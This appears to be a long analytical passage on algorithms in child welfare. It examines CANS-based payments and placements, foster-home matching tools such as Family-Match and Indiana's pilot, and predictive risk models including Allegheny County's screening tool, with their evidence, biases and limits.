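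Staff often mentioned a study which, they said, had proved that the approach worked, although only the programme director could find it for the researchers. The study is by Topitzes, Grove and colleagues (2019), in *Trauma-responsive child welfare services*. It covered 598 children and found that the programme was associated with better permanency but not with greater safety. The agency's own summary, Wellpoint Care Network's *Trauma Informed Care Positively Impacts Child Welfare Outcomes* (2024), gives the results for 2013 to 2016:

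| Outcome | Two programme teams | Two comparison teams |
|---|---|---|
| Reunification with parents | 30% | 20% |
| Guardianship | 14% | 6% |
| Adoption | 14% | 4% |
| Total | 58% | 30% |

Children in the programme also had fewer placements. The differences are large, but the researchers did not randomly assign children to teams. With only two teams on each side, a very good supervisor or easier cases could account for much of the gap. The summary leaves out the finding on safety, which matters because an agency can raise its permanency figures by sending children home sooner.

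The study also can't show that the scoring helped, because the programme combined extensive training, trauma assessments, a new form of case planning and consultations with specialists, including Bruce Perry, the psychiatrist whose work inspired it. The comparison teams used general trauma-informed methods. With that much extra support, the programme's teams might have done equally well without the scoring.

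Saxena and colleagues are only partly correct in describing the study as the work of independent researchers. James Topitzes of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee was the project's outside evaluator, but the second author, Tim Grove, created 7ei, according to his profile at the university. Grove was SaintA's chief clinical officer in 2018, according to Christensen's *Grove at the forefront of push for trauma-informed care*, a profile from his old college. His involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but another agency would need to repeat them before anyone could be confident that the programme works elsewhere.

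### Assessments and the algorithms built on them

Seventeen of the 20 interviewees didn't think of the CANS or 7ei as algorithms, even though they used them every day. They thought of the CANS as a form. When the interviewer asked one permanency consultant how it worked, she realised that staff put in the scores and "it generates the rate".

Saxena and Guha distinguish the assessment from the algorithm. The assessment is the set of 104 items that a caseworker rates to understand a child and explain the child's needs to others. The algorithm is the set of rules that turns those ratings into other results. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families lists three of these results: a mental health screen, a level of need and the supplement to the foster care payment. Agencies can defend the assessment with evidence that trained raters agree, but that evidence doesn't show whether the payment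 or the recommended placement is right. Staff can also dislike the algorithm while valuing the assessment. Twelve staff members said that a child's first CANS was the most useful because it established a starting point for the child's care.

The researchers call the CANS "predictive" and 7ei "prescriptive", but by their own definitions a predictive tool estimates the likelihood of an outcome, while a prescriptive one recommends what to do. The Wisconsin software recommends a level of care and calculates a payment from fixed rules, without forecasting anything. Staff were frustrated that they couldn't change the result without changing the ratings. A forecast they were free to ignore would not have caused this frustration, so the findings on the CANS don't transfer directly to predictive risk models.

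### Discretion, bureaucracy and algorithm

To compare the four tools, Saxena and colleagues developed a framework called Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector (ADMAPS). It has three parts, each with three dimensions:

- **Human discretion:** professional expertise, value judgements, and the rules of thumb that experienced workers use.
- **Bureaucratic processes:** resources and constraints, administration and training, laws and policies.
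- **Algorithmic decision-making:** the data a tool uses, the kind of support it gives, and the uncertainty of its results.

They then counted how many interviewees described each tool as helping or harming on each dimension. These are the counts for three of the nine:

| Tool | Professional expertise | Kind of support | Resources and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANS | 16 or 18 harm | 18 harm | 8 help, 14 harm |
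| Trafficking checklist | 14 help | 15 harm | 12 harm |
| Legal Permanency Status | 8 help | 12 harm | 13 harm |
| 7ei | 17 help | 17 help | 12 help |

The framework is a useful list of questions for an agency about to adopt a tool. For the trafficking checklist, for example, it separates the training value that staff appreciated from the compulsory referral that overloaded HART. But it sorts opinions, and doesn't show which dimension caused the problems in the others.

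Saxena and colleagues conclude that tools should support workers' judgement instead of replacing it. They recommend that tools give several results instead of one, and that staff use them in teams and treat the results as suggestions. They also want checks for gaming, and advise agencies to consider doing without an algorithm where they can't manage conflicts between its uses.

The contrast between the CANS and 7ei seems to support this, but foster parents' pay depended on CANS scores, while nobody's income depended on 7ei scores. If Wisconsin had based payments on 7ei's domain for regulation, caseworkers would have faced the same requests to adjust the score, and a team discussion might not have prevented that. John Lyons designed the CANS for team discussion too. The agency's leaders seem to have understood the problem when they rejected a single index. But a payment has to be a single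 figure, so the advice to give several results can't solve the problem that staff complained about most. One consultant proposed separating the CANS from payments altogether, which would address it, but the state would then need another way to decide what to pay.

Some of the problems would remain with any tool. All the interviewees said that where a child went to live depended mostly on which homes were available. The legislature could remove one of the main reasons for inflating CANS scores by raising a low basic rate, without changing the CANS itself. Sixteen staff said that they had to use the placement the software recommended, whereas the state describes the level as a recommendation, and the 2021 paper reports that staff could seldom follow it because of the shortage of homes.

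Both papers cover one agency and the views of its staff. The researchers sought experienced staff because most case managers leave within two years. Eight of the 20 interviewees were supervisors, and only two were case managers, who do most of the rating. Newer workers may rely on the tools more than their supervisors do, and the programme director said recent graduates were "happy to trust the machine". The researchers did not interview children, parents or foster parents, or measure whether any of the four tools helped or harmed children.

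### Incentives beyond Milwaukee

The direction of the bias may also depend on who does the rating. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study by Lyons and colleagues in which therapists were more likely than caseworkers to find mental health needs on the CANS. Therapists are trained to recognise such needs, but they are also paid to treat them. Caseworkers who recorded a need had to find a provider and arrange appointments, so they had a reason to overlook it. A caseworker in Wisconsin may therefore have had reasons both to understate and to overstate a child's needs.

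California's tiered payments will provide a much larger test. They are due to begin in 2027, but the date will slip if the software isn't ready, according to Children Now (2026), a Californian advocacy group. The governor's budget for 2026–27 includes $2.3 million for training and for making sure that staff use the CANS as its designers intended (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Training should reduce honest disagreements about what counts as a 2. It is less likely to stop deliberate changes to scores, because SaintA's caseworkers were already certified in the CANS, and 16 of the 20 people interviewed there said their training had not prepared them for the conflicts the tool caused. To detect deliberate changes, California could have outside raters assess a sample of children before the new payments begin and again a year later.

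## Algorithms that recommend placements and match children with homes, 1986 to 2026

A CANS level describes a child's needs, but a caseworker still has to find the child somewhere to live, often by that evening. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to help with this choice through placement recommendation, which recommends a type of setting, such as an ordinary foster home or a group home, and matching, which compares particular homes for a particular child.

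### Expert systems of the 1980s

In 1986, John Schuerman and Lynn Vogel described PLACECON, a program to help child welfare staff decide on placements. Saxena and colleagues' 2020 review counts it as an early use of machine learning, but Schuerman and Vogel called it an expert system. Such systems are usually built by asking experienced workers how they decide and writing their answers as if-then rules. One rule might be that a child who has set fires should not go to a home with toddlers. Unlike a machine-learning program, a program built this way does not learn from how past placements turned out, so its advice can only be as good as the experts'.

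The winter 1984/85 newsletter republished by HUSITA (1985), an association for technology in human services, lists an article by Michael Bruce and James Schwab on a decision support system for child placement. *FOCES*, an experimental expert system from 1987, was meant to advise social workers in Roanoke City, Virginia, on which foster home to choose. The project ran into difficulty because the profession had not settled how to select or evaluate foster homes, a problem computing could not solve, and it was hard even to define a good choice.

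Saxena and colleagues found no studies published between 1991 and 2005 that aimed to recommend placements or explain successful ones. They attribute this to the growing popularity of risk assessment and a lack of funding, since the money went to regression models. The difficulty that the Roanoke project met probably contributed too, because agencies already recorded the new reports and findings that risk forms predict, but nobody had an equally convenient record of whether a foster home had been the right one.

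### An algorithm and a team in Illinois

Algorithms for recommending placements returned with the CANS. In Illinois, a multidisciplinary team decided where a child should live, and researchers including John Lyons compared its decisions with those of an algorithm that used the child's CANS ratings. The algorithm chose among six settings, which Saxena and colleagues list from least to most severe: independent living and transitional living (both only for older teenagers), foster home, specialised foster care, group home and residential treatment centre.

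*Patterns of Out-of-Home Placement Decision-Making in Child Welfare* (Chor, McClelland and colleagues, 2013) examined 7,816 decisions about 6,096 children over four years. For children under 16, the team and the algorithm chose the same setting 55.7% of the time. Most of that agreement was on the least restrictive setting (20.4% of decisions) or the most restrictive (18.4%), leaving about 17% for all the settings in between. For older teenagers, they agreed on 37% of decisions. When they disagreed, the team often chose a setting only one level of restrictiveness away from the algorithm's recommendation, such as a residential centre instead of a group home.

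The same group then studied how the children fared, since a disagreement alone doesn't show who was wrong. *Out-of-Home Placement Decision-Making and Outcomes in Child Welfare* (2015) covers 3,911 placement records, again over four years.

| The team's choice | Children's condition at the start | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the algorithm's | Varied with the setting | Consistent improvement in every type of placement |
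| Less restrictive | Less severe | Less improvement than with matching decisions |
| More restrictive | More severe | Fewer clear gains than with matching decisions |

This comparison does not show that children do better when the team follows the algorithm, because the groups already differed on the day the children moved in. Children whom the team placed below the recommended level had milder problems, so they had less room to improve. For example, a child with only two needs rated 2 or 3 cannot resolve five, as a child with six could. Ratings taken during a crisis also tend to fall afterwards wherever the child lives.

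Children placed above the recommended level were in worse condition at the start, and the team may have chosen a stricter setting because it knew of something the algorithm's rules did not count, such as a recent assault or the collapse of three foster homes in a row. If so, these children might have done even worse in the setting the algorithm recommended. The researchers could adjust only for what was on the form, not for what only the team knew.

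The CANS was also used both to recommend placements and to measure improvement. If anyone in Illinois changed ratings to fit a vacancy, as some staff did in Milwaukee, those changes produced part of the agreement between the team and the algorithm. A fair test would choose at random which recommendation to follow when the two differ by one level of care. Most agencies would be uneasy about that, although either the team's choice or the algorithm's was often overruled with no evidence on which was right.

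### How matching differs from risk scoring

A risk score belongs to a family or a child. A matching score belongs to a pair, because it estimates how this child would fare in this home. One way to write such a model is

log-odds of disruption = a + b × (child) + c × (home) + d × (child and home together).

Disruption means that a placement ends early because it has broken down, and its log-odds are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], where p is the probability of disruption. Without the last term, the model would rank the available homes in the same order for every child, so it would rate foster parents rather than match them with children.

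Suppose Daniel is 15 and Maya is eight, both need a home today, and two homes have a free bed. The invented figures are the chances of disruption:

| | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 50% | 40% |
| Maya | 30% | 10% |

Home B is better for both children, but it reduces expected disruptions by 0.2 for Maya and only 0.1 for Daniel. Sending Daniel to A and Maya to B gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 expected disruptions, while the reverse gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A program that minimises total disruptions would therefore put Daniel in the home that is worse for him. His lawyer would have good reason to object. The model can't determine whether the agency should minimise total disruptions or give whichever child is waiting the best available home, so the agency would have to decide.

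Matching a child with a home requires information about the foster parents as well as the child's needs. Saxena and colleagues list foster parents' income, occupation, preferences, training and past performance. They also cite research that children are more stable when carers have the skills for their particular difficulties, when temperaments and expectations fit, and when the family shares the child's cultural background. Distance from the child's home and relatives also matters, as does whether siblings can stay together. But only four of the 50 publications in their review used any characteristics of foster parents, and just one used foster parents' past performance.

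Developers must also choose what counts as success. Disruption is the obvious target, but a carelessly built model would count a placement as a failure when it ended because the child went home. Days to permanency is closer to what agencies want, but it depends heavily on courts and is unknown for children still in care. Dropping those children from the data removes the slowest cases. Adoption tools can count completed adoptions, which are unambiguous but rare.

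### Placements that never happened

The harder problem is that an agency knows only how a child fared in the home where the child was placed, not how the child would have fared in the other four homes on the list. This would matter less if workers placed children at random, but they try to choose well, which biases the record.

Imagine an agency that sends its most difficult children to its most experienced foster parents. In these invented figures, the experienced homes are better for both kinds of child:

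| | Difficult children | Disruption rate | Easier children | Disruption rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced homes | 80 | 45% | 20 | 10% | 38% |
| Ordinary homes | 10 | 70% | 90 | 20% | 25% |

If workers place the more difficult children with experienced foster parents, a model that doesn't account for difficulty will associate experience with worse outcomes. The model can correct for this if the database records how difficult each child was, but not if the worker knew it only from a phone call with the previous foster mother. For pairings of child and home that no sensible worker has tried, a model can only extrapolate.

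Researchers can learn more from placements that the shortage of homes makes close to accidental, such as when a child goes to a family only because it had the one free bed that night. But agencies seldom record which homes the worker considered and which refused, and researchers need that list to tell accidental placements from deliberate ones.

### Evaluations of matching tools

One of the two matching studies in the 2020 review, by Terry Moore and colleagues (2016), described an algorithm that a child welfare agency in Kansas used, apparently the one marketed as Every Child a Priority. Saxena and colleagues report that Moore's team validated it as producing more stable placements, and that it was the only algorithm in the review built from the research literature on child welfare. It took account of siblings, distance from relatives, the agency and the caseworker.

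That is encouraging, but it is a separate question whether children move less because workers see the scores. Researchers can use old records to show that placements with better scores last longer, but good scores may go to children who are easier to care for and would have stayed put anyway. Measuring the effect of showing workers the scores requires a comparison with workers who don't see them.

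Family-Match, a better-known tool with a worse record, recommends adoptive parents for children in foster care. The Associated Press investigated it by filing two dozen public records requests and interviewing more than two dozen social workers, parents and AI experts, and found that it scored children and families on more than 250 sensitive data points. *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?*, the Associated Press's summary of the investigation, reports that two states dropped the tool after initial pilots that ended with only a few adoptions. Virginia knew of one adoption from a two-year test, and Georgia counted two in about a year. Social workers in Florida, Georgia and Virginia said the tool often led them to families who weren't willing to adopt the child.

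These counts are very low for the effort involved, but they don't measure the tool's effect. Adoption from foster care is slow, so a one-year pilot will miss some adoptions that began during it, and nobody counted how many similar children were adopted without the tool. The complaint about unwilling families is more informative. A compatibility score is useless if the family has changed its mind, moved away or never wanted a teenager, and a phone call would establish that sooner than 250 data points would. Florida agencies were more positive, saying the tool gave them a broader pool of prospective parents, but a shared register of families could provide that benefit without any scoring.

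### The federal push and Indiana's pilot

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on foster care that promotes predictive analytics and AI. The order aims, among other things, to recruit and keep caregivers and to "improve caregiver and child matching", a phrase quoted in *AI can help fix what's broken in foster care* (Flatley and Barkley, 2025), an opinion piece that welcomed the order.

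In June 2026, ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered $6 million for about ten projects, each of which must design, test and evaluate a predictive tool. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) linked the offer to the shortage of foster homes and noted that critics of such tools object to surveillance and bias. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, ACF received 21 applications and chose eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. Only some of the projects concern placements or permanency, while others will sort hotline calls or reduce paperwork. ACF's head, Alex Adams, told StateScoop that all of them "focus on decision support, not decision making". States without a grant can still claim federal money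 for half of their qualifying costs.

Indiana is one of the ten. In August, the Indiana Department of Child Services announced its award of roughly $600,000 in *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), which described "predictive risk models" but did not mention matching. Focal News, a local news site, reported the matching plan on 1 December in *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). The three-year project began on 30 September. The department's chief of staff, Harmony Gist, said that AI would probably play some part, although the agency's confidentiality rules currently limit its use. Staff will be able to override a match, and they and foster parents will see the results on a new interface.

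Indiana intends to look for patterns in successful placements and reproduce them. The developers will need data on failed placements too, because the same patterns may be just as common among them. They will also face the full selection problem, because the data come from current placement decisions, which Gist called unstructured and based on intuition.

Showing foster parents the results might persuade a hesitant couple to accept a child they would have refused. It might also give them a reason to turn down a child with a poor score, making a hard-to-place child even harder to place. Indiana could test this by introducing the software in some regions before others and comparing both refusals and moves.

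The tool may save time regardless of its accuracy. A private agency that works with the state told Focal News that its staff search a large spreadsheet by hand.

### Too few homes

Focal News reports that nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living away from home in October 2026. This was slightly fewer than in January 2025, but the number of foster homes had fallen faster. In 2025, 228 children stayed in a department office for more than 23 hours. Ranking homes does not help children in this situation, because no homes are available for them.

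Even a perfect matching model gains little from a short list. Suppose a child's chance of disruption in any given home is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 50%. With n suitable homes available, the best one has an expected chance of

10% + 40% ÷ (n + 1).

With one home that is 30%, the same as picking at random. Two homes bring it down to about 23%, four to 18% and nine to 14%. The second home lowers it more than the third and fourth combined. A real model makes mistakes, so each added home would lower it by less. Children also compete for the same beds, so a good match for one can use up the best home for another.

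Agencies might therefore get more from software that finds more possible homes. Maryland's caseworkers use a tool from the company Binti that searches public and proprietary databases for a child's relatives and generates letters or emails to them. Route Fifty's *Maryland turns to tech to improve foster care outcomes for children* (2026) reports more than 4,500 searches and over 4,300 potential connections. The more important figure is how many children moved in with someone the tool found, since a potential connection may be a relative who never replies.

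ACF has put slightly more money into the supply of foster homes than into the ten analytics pilots. In May 2026, it offered $7 million in prizes to states with the highest or most improved ratio of foster homes to children in care, measured up to September 2027 (ACF, 2026). A state can raise this ratio by licensing more families or by having fewer children in care, and the prize is the same either way. The two programmes overlap, since ACF gave preference for the analytics grants to agencies that had joined A Home for Every Child or promised to. Every state had joined by the time ACF made the awards.

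## Predictive models trained on government records, from the 2010s

Scored forms and the CANS depend on a worker's answers, while a predictive risk model uses existing government records. A worker therefore can't adjust an answer to get the result they want, and the calculation can use hundreds of facts instead of a dozen. But the score can reflect only what some agency has recorded, such as a jail booking or a stay in a clinic.

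### New Zealand's proposal

The idea developed in New Zealand, where the Ministry of Social Development asked University of Auckland researchers led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan whether benefit records could identify children at risk of abuse. According to the summary of the 2012 report in The Hub's *Vulnerable children*, the software gave a child a score whenever a main welfare benefit covering the child began. The score estimated the probability that officials would substantiate abuse or neglect by the child's fifth birthday.

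Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013), in *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, designed the model to score every child who entered the benefit system before the age of two. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children*, these children made up 83% of all children with a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five, and the model's predictive power was "fair, approaching good". Benefit records were therefore an efficient way to find most of these cases, but using them limited scoring to families who needed state support, so the other 17% would never have had a score.

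The government announced in 2012 that it wanted to use such models to offer families help early, subject to a feasibility study and trials. *Predictive Modeling* (2015) tested a version that would use records for the whole population to score newborns, which would have extended the scheme from families on benefits to every birth.

Many New Zealanders disliked the idea of the state rating babies. The philosopher Tim Dare reviewed the ethics of the proposal in 2014. In 2015 the social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a planned study that would have scored newborns and then waited to see which came to harm. She objected that children were "not lab rats". NZFVC's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* lists an April 2016 *New Zealand Herald* article headlined "Privacy at risk in child safety push". By then Vaithianathan's team was about to launch a model in Pennsylvania. Rittenhouse,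 Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it the first automated predictive risk model to support decisions in child protection.

### What the AFST learned from

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had an unusual resource, a data warehouse that linked records from 21 sources. Screeners could already look up a family there, but they had little time to read everything and no rule for weighing it. In 2014 the county asked for proposals, received 15, and chose Vaithianathan's team. It included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a co-author of the New Zealand paper, and Dare reviewed the ethics with Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) puts the total cost at $1,185,424, about a third of it for two outside evaluations. (DHS is the county's Department of Human Services.)

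The score has no effect on reports of abuse or severe neglect, which state law requires the county to investigate. These made up 17% of reports in 2015. For the rest, mostly reports of less severe neglect, the screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate.

Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains how the developers chose which outcome to predict. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment would have been the clearest outcomes, but in almost five years only 21 children had suffered one more than 50 days after a report. Substantiation was not very meaningfully defined for the neglect reports. The team therefore built one model to estimate the chance that a court would remove the child within two years if the county investigated, and another to estimate the chance of a new report within two years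 if it did not. Critics have objected that removal reflects what the agency and the court did, which may differ from what happened to the child.

The data consisted of 76,964 rows from referrals between April 2010 and April 2014. Each row described one child in one referral, so a call about three siblings produced three rows, and a child reported five times appeared in five rows. For each row, software used records from the 90, 180, 365 and 548 days before the call. These covered child protection, the county jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment. The software also used the poverty rate of the ZIP code.

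A few databases can yield many variables. For example, the software can calculate whether a person was ever in jail, for how many days, and how recently, and can do this for the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults. In this way the team arrived at more than 800 candidate variables.

To reduce the number of variables, the team used probit regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. They dropped variables whose weight was small compared with its statistical uncertainty (a t-ratio below 1.6). They then refitted the model on 50 random samples, each containing 30% of the data, and kept the variables with t-ratios above 2.2. This left 112 variables, 71 in the removal model and 59 in the re-referral model, with some in both. The team admitted that both cut-offs were "rather arbitrary". *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American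 Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), begins with that admission.

They also warned against treating the listed variables as causes. If two variables carry much the same information, the procedure may keep one and drop the other, so the list can omit a strong predictor.

The county had agreed to include race if it made the model substantially more accurate. The AUC for predicting removal was 77% with race and 76% without, so the team left it out. Variables such as criminal records still carried some of the influence of race. Without race in the model, Black children made up 51% of the highest risk category and 19% of the lowest, compared with 56% and 15% when it was included.

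The model identified children who were later removed from home better than a much simpler rule would have. That rule treats a referral as high risk if anyone named in it had appeared in at least two referrals over the past year. It flags 21% of referrals, and 15% of the children in them were removed within two years. When the team used the model to flag the same number of referrals, 27% of the children were removed within two years.

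### From two targets to one

The county used the first version from August 2016 to November 2018, then replaced it with a second that predicts only removal. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give several reasons for no longer predicting re-referral. Some children had high scores because their parents were fighting over custody and kept calling the hotline. Black children are most over-represented at the referral stage, so a model that predicts referrals gives them higher scores. Screeners also found that many calls with high re-referral scores did not seem to need an investigation.

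The data also changed. Mental health providers had begun to classify diagnoses differently, so new entries no longer matched those the team had used to set the weights, and the team removed most of these variables. It removed welfare benefits for a similar reason, not because anyone had decided that using them was unfair. The new version used birth records instead, which show, among other things, whether Medicaid paid for the delivery, so a family's poverty could still affect its score.

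At the screeners' request, the second version also used the caller's allegations. The first version had left them out because the developers wanted a measure of long-term risk that screeners could combine with their own reading of the call. That version would have given a family the same score on a given day whether a teacher reported truancy or a drunken parent.

The county first reported an AUC of about 77% for the removal model, and later corrected this to 70%. The team had tested the model on held-out rows, but some of those children had siblings in the training rows. Siblings share their parents' records, so the test included families already in the training data. For the second version, the team put all the children on a referral in either the training set or the test set, and the AUC was 76%. It was 74.4% for Black children and 77.4% for others.

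The same error may explain the AUC of 88% that the team reported for a random forest in early 2017. A random forest combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each built on random parts of the data, and it is very good at picking up details that identify a particular family. After the team corrected the split, the random forest's AUC fell to 76%, about the same as that of the much simpler method the county adopted.

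The team compared four methods for the second version, using 13,577 rows it had held back. Three columns describe referrals the county would label high risk, meaning at least one child scored above 17 and at least one was 16 or younger.

| Method | AUC | Referrals flagged | Flagged referrals followed by a removal | Share of referrals with a removal that the flag caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.0% | 23.4% | 35.4% | 39.3% |
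| LASSO | 76.0% | 23.8% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 76.3% | 25.1% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost (trees built in sequence, each correcting the last) | 75.8% | 26.2% | 46.2% | 57.4% |

The text of the same report gives slightly different figures for LASSO, 43% and 55%, without explaining why. With either set of figures, more than half of the flagged referrals did not lead to a removal, and the flag missed nearly half of the referrals that did. The two tree methods identified a few more removals, partly by flagging more families. The county chose LASSO because it produces a list of weights, which staff can check and correct far more easily than hundreds of linked trees.

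The team also compared scores with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after high-risk referrals as after other referrals, and the odds for any injury were 1.73 times as high. This is some evidence that the score reflects danger to children as well as the agency's habits. As a check, the team looked at cancer, which should have no link with the score. The link was not statistically significant overall, but among children who were not Black the odds were 1.68 times as high, which was statistically significant. The score may therefore partly reflect how much families use this hospital.

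### How LASSO chooses and weights variables

LASSO is a regression with a penalty for using large weights. For each child i, the model computes a probability of removal from the child's variables x and a set of weights b:

pᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₖxᵢₖ)).

A computer then looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|.

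Here n is the number of rows, and yᵢ is 1 if a court removed the child and 0 if not. The first part measures how badly the model fits past cases. It grows when the model gave a low probability to a removal that happened, or a high probability to one that didn't. The second part adds up the sizes of all the weights except the starting value b₀ and multiplies the total by λ, the penalty per unit of weight. Ordinary logistic regression uses only the first part.

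LASSO keeps a variable only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty on its weight. In the simplest case, a linear regression on unrelated variables measured on the same scale, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.1, weights of 0.50, −0.30 and 0.08 become 0.40, −0.20 and 0, so the third variable drops out of the model. Dropping variables is useful when there are hundreds of overlapping ones, many of which seem to matter only because of chance patterns in the data.

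The team set λ by cross-validation. They split the training data into ten parts and, for each of many values of λ, fitted the model on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test once. They kept the value with the best AUC. Of 451 candidate variables, 126 received a weight.

### One referral, scored

Suppose a nurse reports that a mother is using drugs while looking after a baby and a nine-year-old boy. The weights below are invented, and the real model has far more of them, but its second version uses all these kinds of variables.

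| Variable | Weight | Baby | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Child under one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reports about the child in the past year | 0.3 each | 0.3 (one) | 0.6 (two) |
| Months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year | 0.1 each | 0.2 (two) | 0.2 (two) |
| Allegation of drug or alcohol use by a caregiver | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mother married when the child was born | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
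| Total | | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Probability of removal | | 20% | 12% |

The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. The developers had ranked past children by probability and divided them into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means that a child's probability is as high as those of the top 5% of past children. If the 17th group runs from 19% to 24% and the 13th from 11% to 13%, the baby scores 17 and the brother 13. The screener sees only the highest score on the referral, which is 17.

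The baby's probability and score could change even if the danger to the baby stayed the same. One more report about the baby during the year, even a groundless one, would raise the probability to 25% and the score to 18, which would change what the screener sees. If the father had served his two months in another county's jail, the model would have had no record of them, and the probability would have been 17% and the score below 17.

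Showing the highest score among a referral's children makes a high result more likely for large families. Only 15% of individual scores are above 17, but about 24% of referrals in the team's test included a child who scored above 17. If two siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one would be above 17 would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Siblings' scores are similar, so the actual chance is lower.

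The change of target also affected the displayed score. In an example from Vaithianathan and Kulick's report, one child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger sibling scores 7 and 11. The first version would show 15 and the second would show 12.

A score of 20 is a strong but uncertain signal. In the team's test data, around 55% of the children with that score entered care within two years.

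### What screeners see now, and who else sees it

The county has changed the display several times. The first version showed a picture of a thermometer with the score and a category. The highest category was "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could overrule it. The second version replaced the thermometer with a bar running from green at 1 to red at 20.

Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a third version, in place since July 2019, as the most recent. It still predicts whether a court will order the child's removal within two years, and it still leaves out race. When the highest score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 is in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" message instead of the number. When the highest score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" message replaces the number. In all other cases, the screener sees the number.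 According to a 2024 summary by Allegheny County DHS, each message comes with a default decision, which supervisors can override.

Only screeners and their supervisors see the score, not the court or the investigator who visits the family. The county reasoned that a high score might bias the investigator and stigmatise the family. In 2019 it considered showing the score to managers of investigations and using it to replace the state's required risk assessment, but by 2024 it had not given investigators or caseworkers access.

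Some referrals have no score because the software cannot calculate one from names, ages and addresses alone. In April 2017, about 10% of referrals had no score. A family new to the county may have no score for the same reason, even if its home is dangerous.

The county still used the tool in October 2026. The Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This wording is simpler than "removal by court order", but harm and court-ordered removal are different events.

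### The California comparison with SDM

The developers first compared their model with SDM using data from two different places. In Allegheny County, removal was 23 times as common in the model's highest risk group as in its lowest. A study of SDM in California had found a ratio of nine. However, the follow-up period was 24 months in Allegheny County and 18 in California, and removal was almost twice as common in the Allegheny data, so the ratios are weak evidence of which method is better.

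A stronger test applied both methods to Californian children. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan ran it between 2016 and 2018, in a project led by the Children's Data Network at the University of Southern California with the state and several counties as partners. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept*, California had no linked data system like Allegheny's, so the model used only child protection records. SDM placed about 7% of children in its "very high" group. The researchers compared them with the 7% the model ranked highest and followed both groups for two years.

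| Outcome within two years | Model's top 7% | SDM's top 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Placement in foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three or more further referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| A substantiated allegation | 33.0% | 12.8% |

The model did better on all three outcomes, including substantiation, which is much closer to what the SDM form is meant to predict. Children whom SDM rated "very high" had almost the same substantiation rate as those it rated "high" (12.8% against 12.3%). The model had less information about the current incident, because it used what was on file around the time of the call, while an investigator completes the SDM form after visiting the family.

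The foster care figures need more caution, because the researchers had trained their model to predict placement and SDM's developers had not. SDM's 50.3% is far above the 13% in the earlier Californian study, a gap that six more months of follow-up can't explain. The most likely reason is that the comparison counted children who entered care as a direct result of the current investigation, whereas SDM's own studies mainly follow families whose children are still at home. If so, part of the model's success came from identifying crises that had already begun when someone called.

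Fewer than half of the 230,104 children in the test had a completed SDM risk assessment, although the researchers report that the results held when they analysed those children separately. The SDM ratings also came from busy workers, some of whom may have filled in the form badly. The test is therefore a fair one of SDM as California used it, but it does not show how well the form could work if filled in carefully.

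The researchers had also built the AFST, and both have interests in a company that sells data analysis. No team without such a stake has published a repeat of the comparison. Most importantly, the comparison ranked old cases and no screener saw the model's scores, so it can't show whether the scores would have led to better decisions. California later abandoned its plan to introduce a model, partly over concerns about racial equity.

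### Records or ratings?

The Illinois placement algorithm and most of the research models that Saxena and colleagues reviewed were built on psychometric assessments, whereas the AFST was trained on administrative records, such as dates of jail bookings, earlier referrals and details from birth certificates. Screeners in Allegheny County rate each report for risk and safety, but the model does not use those ratings.

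California's trial model used more than 300 variables from the state's case records as well as answers from SDM's hotline tool, so its inputs included some of the judgements it was supposed to improve on. Oregon DHS built its tool from its child welfare database alone, without text or voice recordings, according to the agency's *Safety at Screening Tool* (2019).

Administrative records also contain human judgements. An earlier finding of neglect records an investigator's conclusion, and a removal records an agency's request and a judge's agreement. Researchers test whether raters using a psychometric instrument agree with one another, but nobody has tested this for the workers whose judgements are in these records.

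### Adoption elsewhere

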